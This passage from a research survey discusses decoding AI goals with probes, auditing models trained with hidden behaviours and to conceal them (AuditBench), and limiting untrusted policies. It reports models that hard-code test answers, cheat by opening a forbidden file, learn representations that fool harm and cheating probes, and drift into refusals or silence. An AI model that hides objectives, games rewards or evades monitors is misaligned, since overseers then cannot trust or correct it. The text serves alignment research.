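Language models can play personas whose preferences are quite different from the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. When they applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded while Gemma played the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's utilities. If the probe had only learned what the assistant likes, the correlation should have been about −0.15, which was the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the evil persona's.

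They also compared the probe's output for harmful and harmless responses. Harmful responses scored 4.52 lower on average under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. Steering also worked across personas, and could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. When the researchers added the vector during open-ended conversation, a language-model judge rated how evil each persona was. The evil persona's rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale.

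The same reading can therefore accompany opposite goals. A high reading indicates that the current persona favours a task, whether that is writing a birthday poem or writing ransomware. A developer who had studied only the default assistant might treat high readings as a sign of good behaviour, and so encourage harmful behaviour under the evil persona. To interpret a reading, she would need to know which tasks receive high readings in which contexts. She could test many of them, but her tests could still miss a persona that appears only in a situation she hadn't tried.

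The extent of the sharing is uncertain. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The earlier report tested nearly the same character with a slightly different probe and found a correlation of −0.16, so the result seems sensitive to small changes in the setup. In Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless responses but didn't reverse it.

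Most of these personas also came from prompts. When Gilg and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the new model's utilities, and the new model's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. However, a probe for a smaller Llama model partly carried over to fine-tuned characters. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning matters for safety because goal misgeneralisation comes from training. If training can move preferences to a different direction, a probe fitted beforehand may stop working.

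### The location of a target

A target's location is easier to check than a preference, since researchers know where the target is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that was prompted to reach a goal square on a grid written out as text. The researchers trained a small nonlinear network to predict from the model's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The network was right for about 70% of squares, compared with less than 40% for a linear probe. According to the study's poster, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were each exactly right at least 80% of the time on the smallest grids. On the largest, this fell to 40% or less, although the average error stayed below two squares.

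The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from wrong beliefs or from not pursuing the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that wrong beliefs explain many of the mistakes. However, two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a random wrong move would sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how strongly the 58% supports this explanation. The match improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

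A probe's accuracy also depends on whether it is applied before or after the model reasons about its next move. Before the reasoning, the map probe was right for 75% of squares, and a separate probe could predict the move 42% of the time. After the reasoning, the map probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the move probe's rose to 66%. The activations were harder to edit than to read. Replacing them at a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, and the researchers could change the moves only by editing every layer at once.

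The most revealing result about the model's goals came from its behaviour. When the researchers added a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves in those grids went towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. The map probe could not show this attraction to keys because its labels covered only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares. It could locate the goal only because the prompt had already specified one.

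### The content of an objective

An auditor usually has no such label, because she is trying to discover an objective that nobody has told her about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various tools help with this. The researchers trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is to hard-code the answers to tests when the model can't solve a programming problem. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which made 56 models in all.

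The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus starting the target's replies for it | 51.6% |
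| Chat, plus having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote many varied inputs for the investigator. Without those inputs, these tools were no better than chat alone. None of the three requires access to activations.

Tools that read or edit activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. When targets had the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering for honesty did particularly badly because it led targets to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

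Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence but the investigator failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive-programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could write the start of the model's replies or have the model continue plain text.

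A better investigator would probably close some of this gap. In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four human teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had planted in a model. But in other ways AuditBench may be easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find and narrow fine-tuning of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. An objective that emerged gradually throughout training might be more diffuse.

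The investigator's ten guesses are a rough uncertainty set over the model's effective goal. Even with the best tool, the planted behaviour was missing from that set in 42% of runs. Averaged over all the tools, it was missing in 78% of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A developer who prepared for the worst of the ten guesses would often have prepared for the wrong behaviour, and outside a benchmark she would have no answer key to check against.

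## Could a decoded goal be the quantity that worst-case reasoning bounds?

If auditing tools improved, an auditor might be able to read something like a goal from a network's activations as a number. A pessimist could then use that number as the estimate in $\hat V - b$, or treat several readings as an uncertainty set. For the worst case to protect the designer, a reading would need:

- a causal role, so that the network's choices change when the quantity changes;
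- a known scale and sign, so that a difference in the reading corresponds to a known difference in worth;
- an error bound that holds in situations unlike those used to fit the decoder;
- a meaning in terms the designer cares about, such as getting the coin;
- reliability after training or planning has optimised against it.

High accuracy on held-out examples isn't enough. Suppose a probe recognises 98% of unsafe plans, and a planner considers 1,000 unsafe plans that all have high predicted reward. The probe will miss about 20 of them, and the planner will probably choose one of those.

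When a pessimistic agent takes the minimum over more than one decoded goal, their scales matter. If one decoder scores plans from 0 to 1 and another scores them from 50 to 100, the minimum always comes from the first, so the second has no influence. A decoded goal with the wrong sign is worse, because the agent then prefers the plans it was supposed to avoid.

As the probing experiments showed, a probe can read information from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens job applicants and represents an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. In the simplest case, the score is a linear function of the activations, $s(z) = \langle w, z \rangle + b$, and the concept lies along a direction $v$ of length 1. Moving the activations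 one unit along $v$ changes the score by $\langle w, v \rangle$, which can be zero even if a probe reads the concept perfectly.

### Training on a reading

Two studies from Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested what happens to a probe when its output becomes part of the training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. A stronger model with web search checked Gemma's claims and its attempts to correct them. They trained probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations. During Gemma's training, one probe flagged doubtful claims, and Gemma maintained, retracted or corrected each one. The reward was another probe's score for the result, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

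The finished system, which keeps its probes running and picks the best of 32 attempted corrections, produced 58% fewer false claims. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, and only these would remain if the policy ran alone.

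The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change what the policy wrote but not how the copy represented that text. After training, the probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained policy, although this was checked on only one training run. The policy still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Prasad and colleagues warn that more optimisation might eventually produce a policy that fools the probes.

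Fel and colleagues compared frozen readings with ones that training could alter. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the target number was also in a file that the prompt told the model not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. When they subtracted a probe's score for cheating from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, it opened a forbidden file at most 0.4% of the time.

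The effect on the probe depended on how its score entered training. Let $g(z)$ be the score for the activations $z$ that the model computes while writing text $\tau$ in response to prompt $x$. If the gradient passes through the score, it has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[g(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[g(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\tau \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(z)\big]$$

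The first part makes the model write different text. The second makes it represent the same text differently, which can lower the score without changing behaviour. With both parts, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. With only the first part, or with a separate frozen model doing the scoring, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the information was still there.

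In a similar experiment on harmful answers, a probe on Mistral-7B gave the harmful answer a higher harm score than the safe one in 87% of pairs before training. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, the same probe did so in only 30% of pairs. A pessimist relying on it would usually have preferred the harmful answer. New probes still gave the harmful answer the higher score in 83% to 87% of pairs.

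Refitting is a remedy, but it requires fresh labels from someone who can still recognise the concept, so it doesn't help with a goal that nobody has thought to label. Fel and colleagues tested the cheating probes on text that the original model had written, so the 97% doesn't measure how well a new probe would catch whatever cheating the trained model might invent.

Freezing the scorer does not fully solve the problem either. In the harmlessness experiment, it kept the original probe at 84%. But with extended training, the model's answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which were harmless and correctly got low harm scores.

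### When the labels can't separate two features

Fel and colleagues also used readings to change what a network relies on, in a setting much like the coin game. Every waterbird in their training photos appeared over water and every land bird over land, so the network couldn't learn from the labels whether the bird or the background mattered. A network trained in the usual way was 51.6% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalizing reliance on the background raised that to between 93% and 97.7%.

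To find the background direction, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences in activations. They didn't need labels for the type of bird, but they had to know that the background was the problem. In a related test on chest X-rays, a language model chose which features to discount after being told only to look for cues that weren't evidence of the disease. This worked about as well as training on balanced data, though both methods did poorly on the hardest group of patients.

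When the image network was frozen, penalising the average difference gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group, while penalising the direction found by a trained probe gave about 80%, even though the probe's direction was better for detecting the background. When the network could change, it could encode the background in a new direction, so the researchers had to keep recalculating the one they penalised. They prove that in a simple linear model, training immediately starts to encode a feature elsewhere once its direction is removed, at a rate proportional to the feature's usefulness for the task. A feature that predicts reward as well as the wall did would therefore tend to return quickly.

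### How the decoded signals compare

| Signal | Causal role | Scale | Meaning for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a target | Yes, but weaker off the usual route | None | Clear |
| Plan | Strong | None in units of reward | Clear |
| Chance of success | Uncertain | Probability | Success as the grader defines it |
| Confidence in the current approach | Affects backtracking but not choice between options | Arbitrary | How well things are going, by an unknown standard |
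| Preference between tasks | Strong in one model, weak in another | Utility estimated from choices | Depends on the persona |
| A named concept, such as harm | Varies with the task | Sometimes a calibrated probability | Clear |

None of these signals has an error bound outside the data used to fit its decoder. Prasad and colleagues' probes come closest, because predictions made with 90% probability were right about 90% of the time on validation data. But calibration is an average over examples, so it doesn't protect a planner that searches for the highest score. Researchers trained a model against the decoder's reading only for named concepts.

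Named concepts do best overall, but they are not goals. A probe for the coin indicates whether the network represents the coin, and the designer still has to decide how much to value the coin. However, a pessimistic planner could use concepts as features in its reward hypotheses.

### A planner with several decoders

Suppose we have a transition model that predicts what the agent would observe under each plan, and a network whose activations we can read on those predicted observations. Each decoder $d$ converts the activations into a reward, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of decoders that fit the labelled data. The planner then chooses

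$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \hat V_d(\pi).$$

Filling $\mathcal{D}$ is the difficult part. Suppose one activation switches on when the agent gets the coin and ten others switch on when it reaches the wall. In the training levels all eleven switch on together, so any linear decoder whose weights add up to 1 predicts the reward perfectly. Probe training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which spreads the weight evenly and gives the ten wall activations a total of $10/11$, or about 0.91. On a new level, the straight run to the wall therefore scores 0.91 and the detour through the coin scores 0.9. Training twenty such probes from different starting weights wouldn't help, because they would all reach the same single best solution.

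The designers need decoders that agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues place their ACE algorithm in a family of "diversification" methods that search for such alternatives. One of these, DivDis, trains several output heads on one model and penalises dependence between their predictions on unlabelled data. In the coin game, the unlabelled data would have to include levels where the coin has moved. These methods usually end by choosing one alternative, as the human did for ACE, whereas a pessimist would keep them all.

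Using several decoders helps the planner mainly when one plan does well under all of them, so too much variety is also a risk. Weights of 3 on the wall and −2 on the coin add up to 1, so this decoder fits the training data too, although it penalizes taking the coin. It does no harm when the agent can both get the coin and reach the wall, because every decoder whose weights add up to 1 gives the detour 0.9. But in a level where the agent can have only one of them, the coin alone scores −2 under this decoder, and the wall alone scores −2 under the decoder with the weights swapped. Restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 raises both worst cases to 0, but the planner still has no reason to prefer either and, as in the two-door level, does best by choosing at random.

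This planner also replaces the end-to-end policy, making the decisions itself using concepts supplied by the network. Decoding the old policy's goal would only help the planner pursue that goal, as with rewards recovered from behaviour.

### A deployer with several decodings

A person deciding whether to release a policy needs less from the decodings of its goal. She can list every plausible one and refuse if any is unacceptable. She doesn't need a planner, and she doesn't need a scale because she only has to judge each decoding acceptable or not. But the true goal has to be on her list, or close enough to something on it.

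A longer list makes that more likely but also produces more false alarms. If ten decoders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting an unacceptable goal, she will refuse 40% of good policies. If a good policy is worth 1 and the old system 0.6, she loses an average of 0.16 for each good policy she considers.

The deployer also has to decide what counts as a separate decoding. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it means for a mouse in a maze to want cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to claim for later. Any goal can be refined like this without end, and many of the refinements will fit the available evidence. Some of these will usually be unacceptable, so if she considered them all, she would almost never release anything. She could reasonably ignore differences that don't affect behaviour where she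 plans to use the policy, but only if she knows where that is and what each decoding predicts there.

For the final check, it would be safer for her to fit new probes to the finished network than to use probes she had kept out of training. In Fel and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, passing gradients through a probe at layer 19 also degraded the original probes at other layers, from about layer 6 onwards.

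### Just retarget the search

Designers might be able to replace a goal that training happened to produce, instead of bounding it. John Wentworth (2022) proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and calls it "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that an AI will form an internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as what the user intends, and that it will develop a general-purpose search process that can take different goals as input.

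His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, explains the second assumption using route-finding. An algorithm that finds routes on a map accepts any start and destination. It can also call itself on smaller problems, so finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. If a network contained a similar algorithm, designers could find it, find the concept they wanted, and connect the two.

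The designer would then know the effective goal because she had set it. She could also make it cautious, for example by having the search maximise the lowest score across several concepts of what the user might intend. Wentworth himself wouldn't trust the basic method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects designers would have to build the target from the AI's own concepts and retarget the search repeatedly while it was still forming during training.

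Rohin Shah, lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied in the comments that the systems people care about probably won't contain a search of this kind. Considering huge numbers of plans takes a lot of computation, so training should favour heuristics, shortcuts that suggest a few good plans. If a model considers only ten plans, the result depends mostly on how those ten were chosen, and changing the final comparison may achieve little. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any objective, but its shortcuts are for judging winning positions, and they would be useless if someone asked it to have as many pawns as possible.

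Wentworth answered that some heuristics don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignoring walls is a useful guide to any destination. He also clarified that designers should retarget only the outermost search and leave it free to set its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on habits suited to their training.

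Results from small networks give Shah's side some support. Edits to the maze network worked less well away from its usual route. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested Wentworth's idea directly in Craftax and found reflexes tied to particular goals but no search that could be redirected. The paper suggests that agents built on language models may be different, since their training text covers almost anything we might want them to pursue. A prompt can already redirect such agents to new tasks, though the model that made detours for useless keys shows that the prompt doesn't fully determine what they pursue.

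The assumption about concepts is also unsettled. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth wrote that retargeting was still his aim and that the main obstacle was understanding which concepts are natural, meaning that very different minds would all arrive at them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions soon make individual molecules unpredictable, so any observer ends up describing the gas by its energy, volume and number of particles. One commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not form them in a usable way. If so, there might be no suitable concept to connect to the search, even if the search were clearly visible in the activations.

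### Does a goal have one internal code?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that systems contain goals that can be decoded. They point out that two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. A single system might also have several processes for the same goal. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is looking for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around, but nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

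They support the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, whether it was linear or not.

We can learn little about activations from this result. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information about its task, but different networks can store it in different arrangements. For example, reordering ten hidden units, along with their connections, gives 3,628,800 versions of a network that all compute the same function. A classifier of raw weights has to recognise the task in every arrangement that training might produce. A probe on activations usually has to learn only one network's arrangement, and the probes for plans and harm show that this is often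 possible. The "goals" in this experiment were also just two ways of sorting points, with no actions or consequences.

The objection is stronger against a decoder fitted to one network and used on another. Prasad and colleagues' probes carried over to the trained policy, probably because it started from the same weights as the frozen copy. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the average difference between harmful and safe activations could rotate by about 50° while the original probe stayed accurate. But separately trained networks don't share starting weights, and even sharing them may not be enough, since the preference probe failed on a model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

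The causal test has trouble when one network encodes a goal in several ways. Removing Gemma's preference vector barely changed its choices, so bounding that vector would have left other routes to the same choices unbounded. The yellow-seeking mouse raises a different problem. Even if a decoder recovered "yellow" perfectly, the designer would still need to know what else in the world was yellow.

### Testing decoders on planted rewards

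A goal decoder's error is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. In a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described a plan to build small networks in which he knew how the reward was represented, check whether probes could find that representation, and then try the successful probes on more realistic networks. The results there would help him build better test cases.

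He found it very easy to see how his first toy networks planned, and decided they were unrealistic. He therefore turned to the network that plays Sokoban, expecting it to contain candidate plans and evaluations of them. He avoided language models because their goals seemed too hard to probe for. Later work on Sokoban networks found the plans, but the competition between them didn't measure reward.

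Researchers could estimate a decoder's reliability by testing it on many networks with planted rewards. If it found the right reward in all 300 networks tested, they could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of networks produced in the same way. But a planted reward may be simpler than one that emerges from training, so the estimate might not apply to the networks they worry about.

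The coin game would make a good test. Researchers could train some networks to seek the coin and others to seek the wall, using levels where the coin is away from the wall, and confirm each network's goal from its behaviour. They would then give the decoder only activations from the original levels, where both kinds of network behave alike. A decoder that could distinguish the two kinds would have found something that can't be inferred from behaviour on those levels. It might still fail on an agent trained only on the original levels, because that agent may never have learned to represent the coin.

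## Can one be cautious about what a policy does without knowing what it wants?

Even if nobody can read a policy's goal, designers can limit its actions. They can restrict it to actions a trusted person might have taken, have it hand over control in unfamiliar situations, or block actions that might cause harm. Designers are then uncertain about the trusted person's behaviour or an action's effects, which are both easier to observe than a goal.

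### Imitating only when the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the worst case to predictions of what a demonstrator would do. Their imitator starts with a collection of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives probabilities for the next action after any history. It updates the models' weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that model and all those above it. The imitator takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any model in this set, $\Pi^\alpha$, gives it, and uses the leftover probability $\theta$ to ask the demonstrator to choose:

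$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h)$$

With two models and two actions, this might give:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

PEPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, also takes a minimum over several policies, but it rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The imitator leaves them unscaled, and the amount by which they fall short of 1 is the probability that it asks for help.

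Suppose model 1 is right. The demonstrator picks action 2 in 30% of the cases where the imitator asks, so action 2 happens with probability $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, compared with 0.3 if the demonstrator acted alone. In general, if the true model is in the set, asking can make an action at most $1 + \theta$ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible. But a factor of 1.2 at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions about six times as likely, so safety over a long run depends on asking becoming rare.

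Cohen and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is the imitator's probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite. This still allows the imitator to ask forever at a falling rate. If $\theta$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, the sum would be finite and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. They also prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If it does, events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, even in an environment that never restarts after a mistake. This last bound is weak, however, because even for very rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability of causing one reduces the bound only about eightfold.

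The imitator did much better than its bounds in a simulated travel agency, where it had to learn three fussy clients' restaurant preferences from an employee. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match what they wanted. The imitator considered 531,441 models with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the employee an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of $\theta^3$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to help predict how often the imitator will ask.

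The theory assumes that the collection contains the demonstrator's exact policy, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Designers must also set $\alpha$ well below that policy's prior weight without knowing the weight.

In the coin game, such an imitator could watch a person play the original levels and keep both a coin-seeking and a wall-seeking model of that person. On a new level, the models disagree where the routes to the coin and the wall split. If each model assigns 97% probability to its own direction and 3% to the other, the imitator takes each direction with probability 3% and asks the rest of the time. It can therefore ask at the right place without identifying the correct model. But if every model in the set is wall-seeking, the imitator runs past the coin without asking.

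### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator's performance is limited by its demonstrator's. To get a more capable policy, developers often fine-tune an imitator with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty may not keep the policy's behavior close to that of the people the imitator learned from.

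But an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models. For any model of a careful person, there is another that behaves identically until some new event $E$ and then maximises reward by any means. Both fit the data from before $E$ equally well, so that data doesn't change their relative weights. Suppose the second model has 0.1% of the total weight. After $E$, a policy can follow it forever with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The total is bounded because each reward-maximising action raises the imitator's weight on that model, so the imitator assigns the next such action a higher probability. If the real person would never act this way, the policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

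Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. After a new event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with a KL penalty that depends mainly on how complex the event and the reward function are. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened before, but their number falls extremely slowly.

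Using the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy avoids this problem. Its probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's, provided the true model is in the set, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pessimist}}) \;\geq\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{demonstrator}}).$$

A limit on the left-hand side therefore also limits the right-hand side. In the example, the careful model gives the reward-maximising actions zero probability, so the minimum is zero and no policy with a finite KL budget can take them. The policy may sometimes have no acceptable action, and then it has to ask for help.

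The guarantee is only as strict as the budget. A budget of 10 nats for a whole episode would allow a policy to always do something that the demonstrator does in one episode out of 22,000. The guarantee therefore protects against a feared outcome only if the demonstrator almost never causes it.

The paper's experiment used the language model Mixtral to test the failure of ordinary imitation. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, as scored by another model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. With a KL budget of 20 nats per episode, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since Mixtral readily continued a pattern of silence once one had begun.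 With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would go like this, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the KL divergence per token was lower but silence was at least as common, so a low per-token figure can be misleading.

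The experiment used only three agents per budget, and silence is a mild failure. The experiment also didn't test the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a language model. An ensemble might approximate this imitator, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible kind of demonstrator.

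### Letting an untrusted policy choose from trusted options

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit, called quantilisation, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A $q$-quantiliser starts with a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as what a person might do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top share $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

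$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser's is at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even for harms nobody has thought of, and for any utility function used to rank the actions.

A similar limit works for a policy whose goal is unknown. Suppose a trusted policy proposes ten actions and an untrusted network picks one of them. If one in 10,000 of the trusted policy's proposals would be disastrous, the probability that the network picks a disastrous action is at most one in 1,000. This bound holds even if the network picks a disastrous action whenever one is proposed.

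Keeping the limit on expected harm low makes the network less capable. If the trusted policy would come up with a brilliant plan once in a million tries, the network needs about a million proposals to have a good chance of getting one, and the limit on its expected harm is then a million times the trusted policy's expected harm.

The bound also applies only to a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a trusted policy makes 20 routine decisions by tossing a coin, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences causes harm. A 0.5-quantiliser that takes the better-ranked option at each decision could always produce that sequence. Each action would be only twice as likely as before, but the probability of harm would rise from about one in a million to certainty. Applying the quantiliser's limit to whole sequences prevents this, but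 requires it to compare whole sequences. A KL budget for a whole episode also helps if it is small enough. A policy that always produces the harmful sequence has a KL divergence of 13.9 nats from the trusted policy, which a budget of 10 rules out and a budget of 20 allows.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilising beats imitating the base distribution. He writes the designer's true reward as $U + I$, where $U$ is the stated reward and $I$ is whatever it leaves out. If $I$ is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' average reward by at most $k$, a $q$-quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average $U$ minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. But if $I$ can be hugely positive or negative, only imitation has any guarantee, because a few extremely good actions can offset terrible ones in the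 demonstrators' average, and the quantiliser might select the terrible ones.

In Carey's three experiments, quantilisers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the stated reward. A 0.01-quantiliser did much better than imitation on a simulated hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on a car-driving task and on video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, but the guarantee is for an exact quantiliser and Carey's networks only approximated one.

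### Asking before the mistake

Asking for help requires the agent to notice that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this with an ordinary PPO agent trained on the original coin levels. A second network, trained on levels with moved coins, served as the expert. The first agent then played 1,000 such levels, and the expert chose the action whenever the agent asked for help.

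The agent first asked for help whenever its action probabilities looked uncertain, which the researchers measured in five ways. With each measure, the agent got more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. It mostly asked too late, when it was already at the right-hand wall. This makes sense if it was confident about running right and became uncertain only when the level didn't end.

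The researchers next used an anomaly detector trained on observations from the original levels. It did slightly better than the uncertainty measures when given the raw image and clearly better when given the agent's internal features. Random requests still did about as well as the detector, probably because some of them come before the agent reaches the coin, when the expert can still help. The better-performing detector also triggered requests throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

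To find out what was missing, the researchers trained two networks on the moved-coin levels themselves to decide when to ask. This isn't a practical method, because it needs the very levels that the agent is supposed to find unfamiliar, but it shows what was possible. Both did far better than every other method:

| What the network saw | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
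| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second network seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were, so the researchers suspect that the agent's features left out the coin. If the features did leave it out, no rule for asking that relies on them can react when the coin is moved.

More recent work has made the problem more precise without solving it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent must learn when to hand over control to an expert it never met during training. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help in unfamiliar states, and the bound on its average shortfall in reward falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps in a state space with $n$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. The designers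 also have to supply a measure of distance between states. In the coin game, this measure would have to treat a moved coin as a large change, although the coin covers only a few pixels.

An expert can also limit what the agent achieves. Berthelot (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared methods that let a learning agent consult an imperfect controller, such as a hand-designed gait for a robot. No method was best everywhere. On two tasks where the controller was already close to the best reinforcement learning could do alone, none of the methods beat the controller within a million steps. Berthelot leaves open whether more training would have helped.

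### Blocking actions that might do harm

Another option is to let the policy propose whatever it likes and check each action before it happens. Bengio and colleagues derive a bound for this kind of guard. The guard holds several theories of the world, weighted by how well they explain the data, and selects a set $\mathcal{T}^\alpha$ by the same rule that the pessimistic imitator uses for its models. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $D$ the data and $x$ the situation together with the proposed action, then

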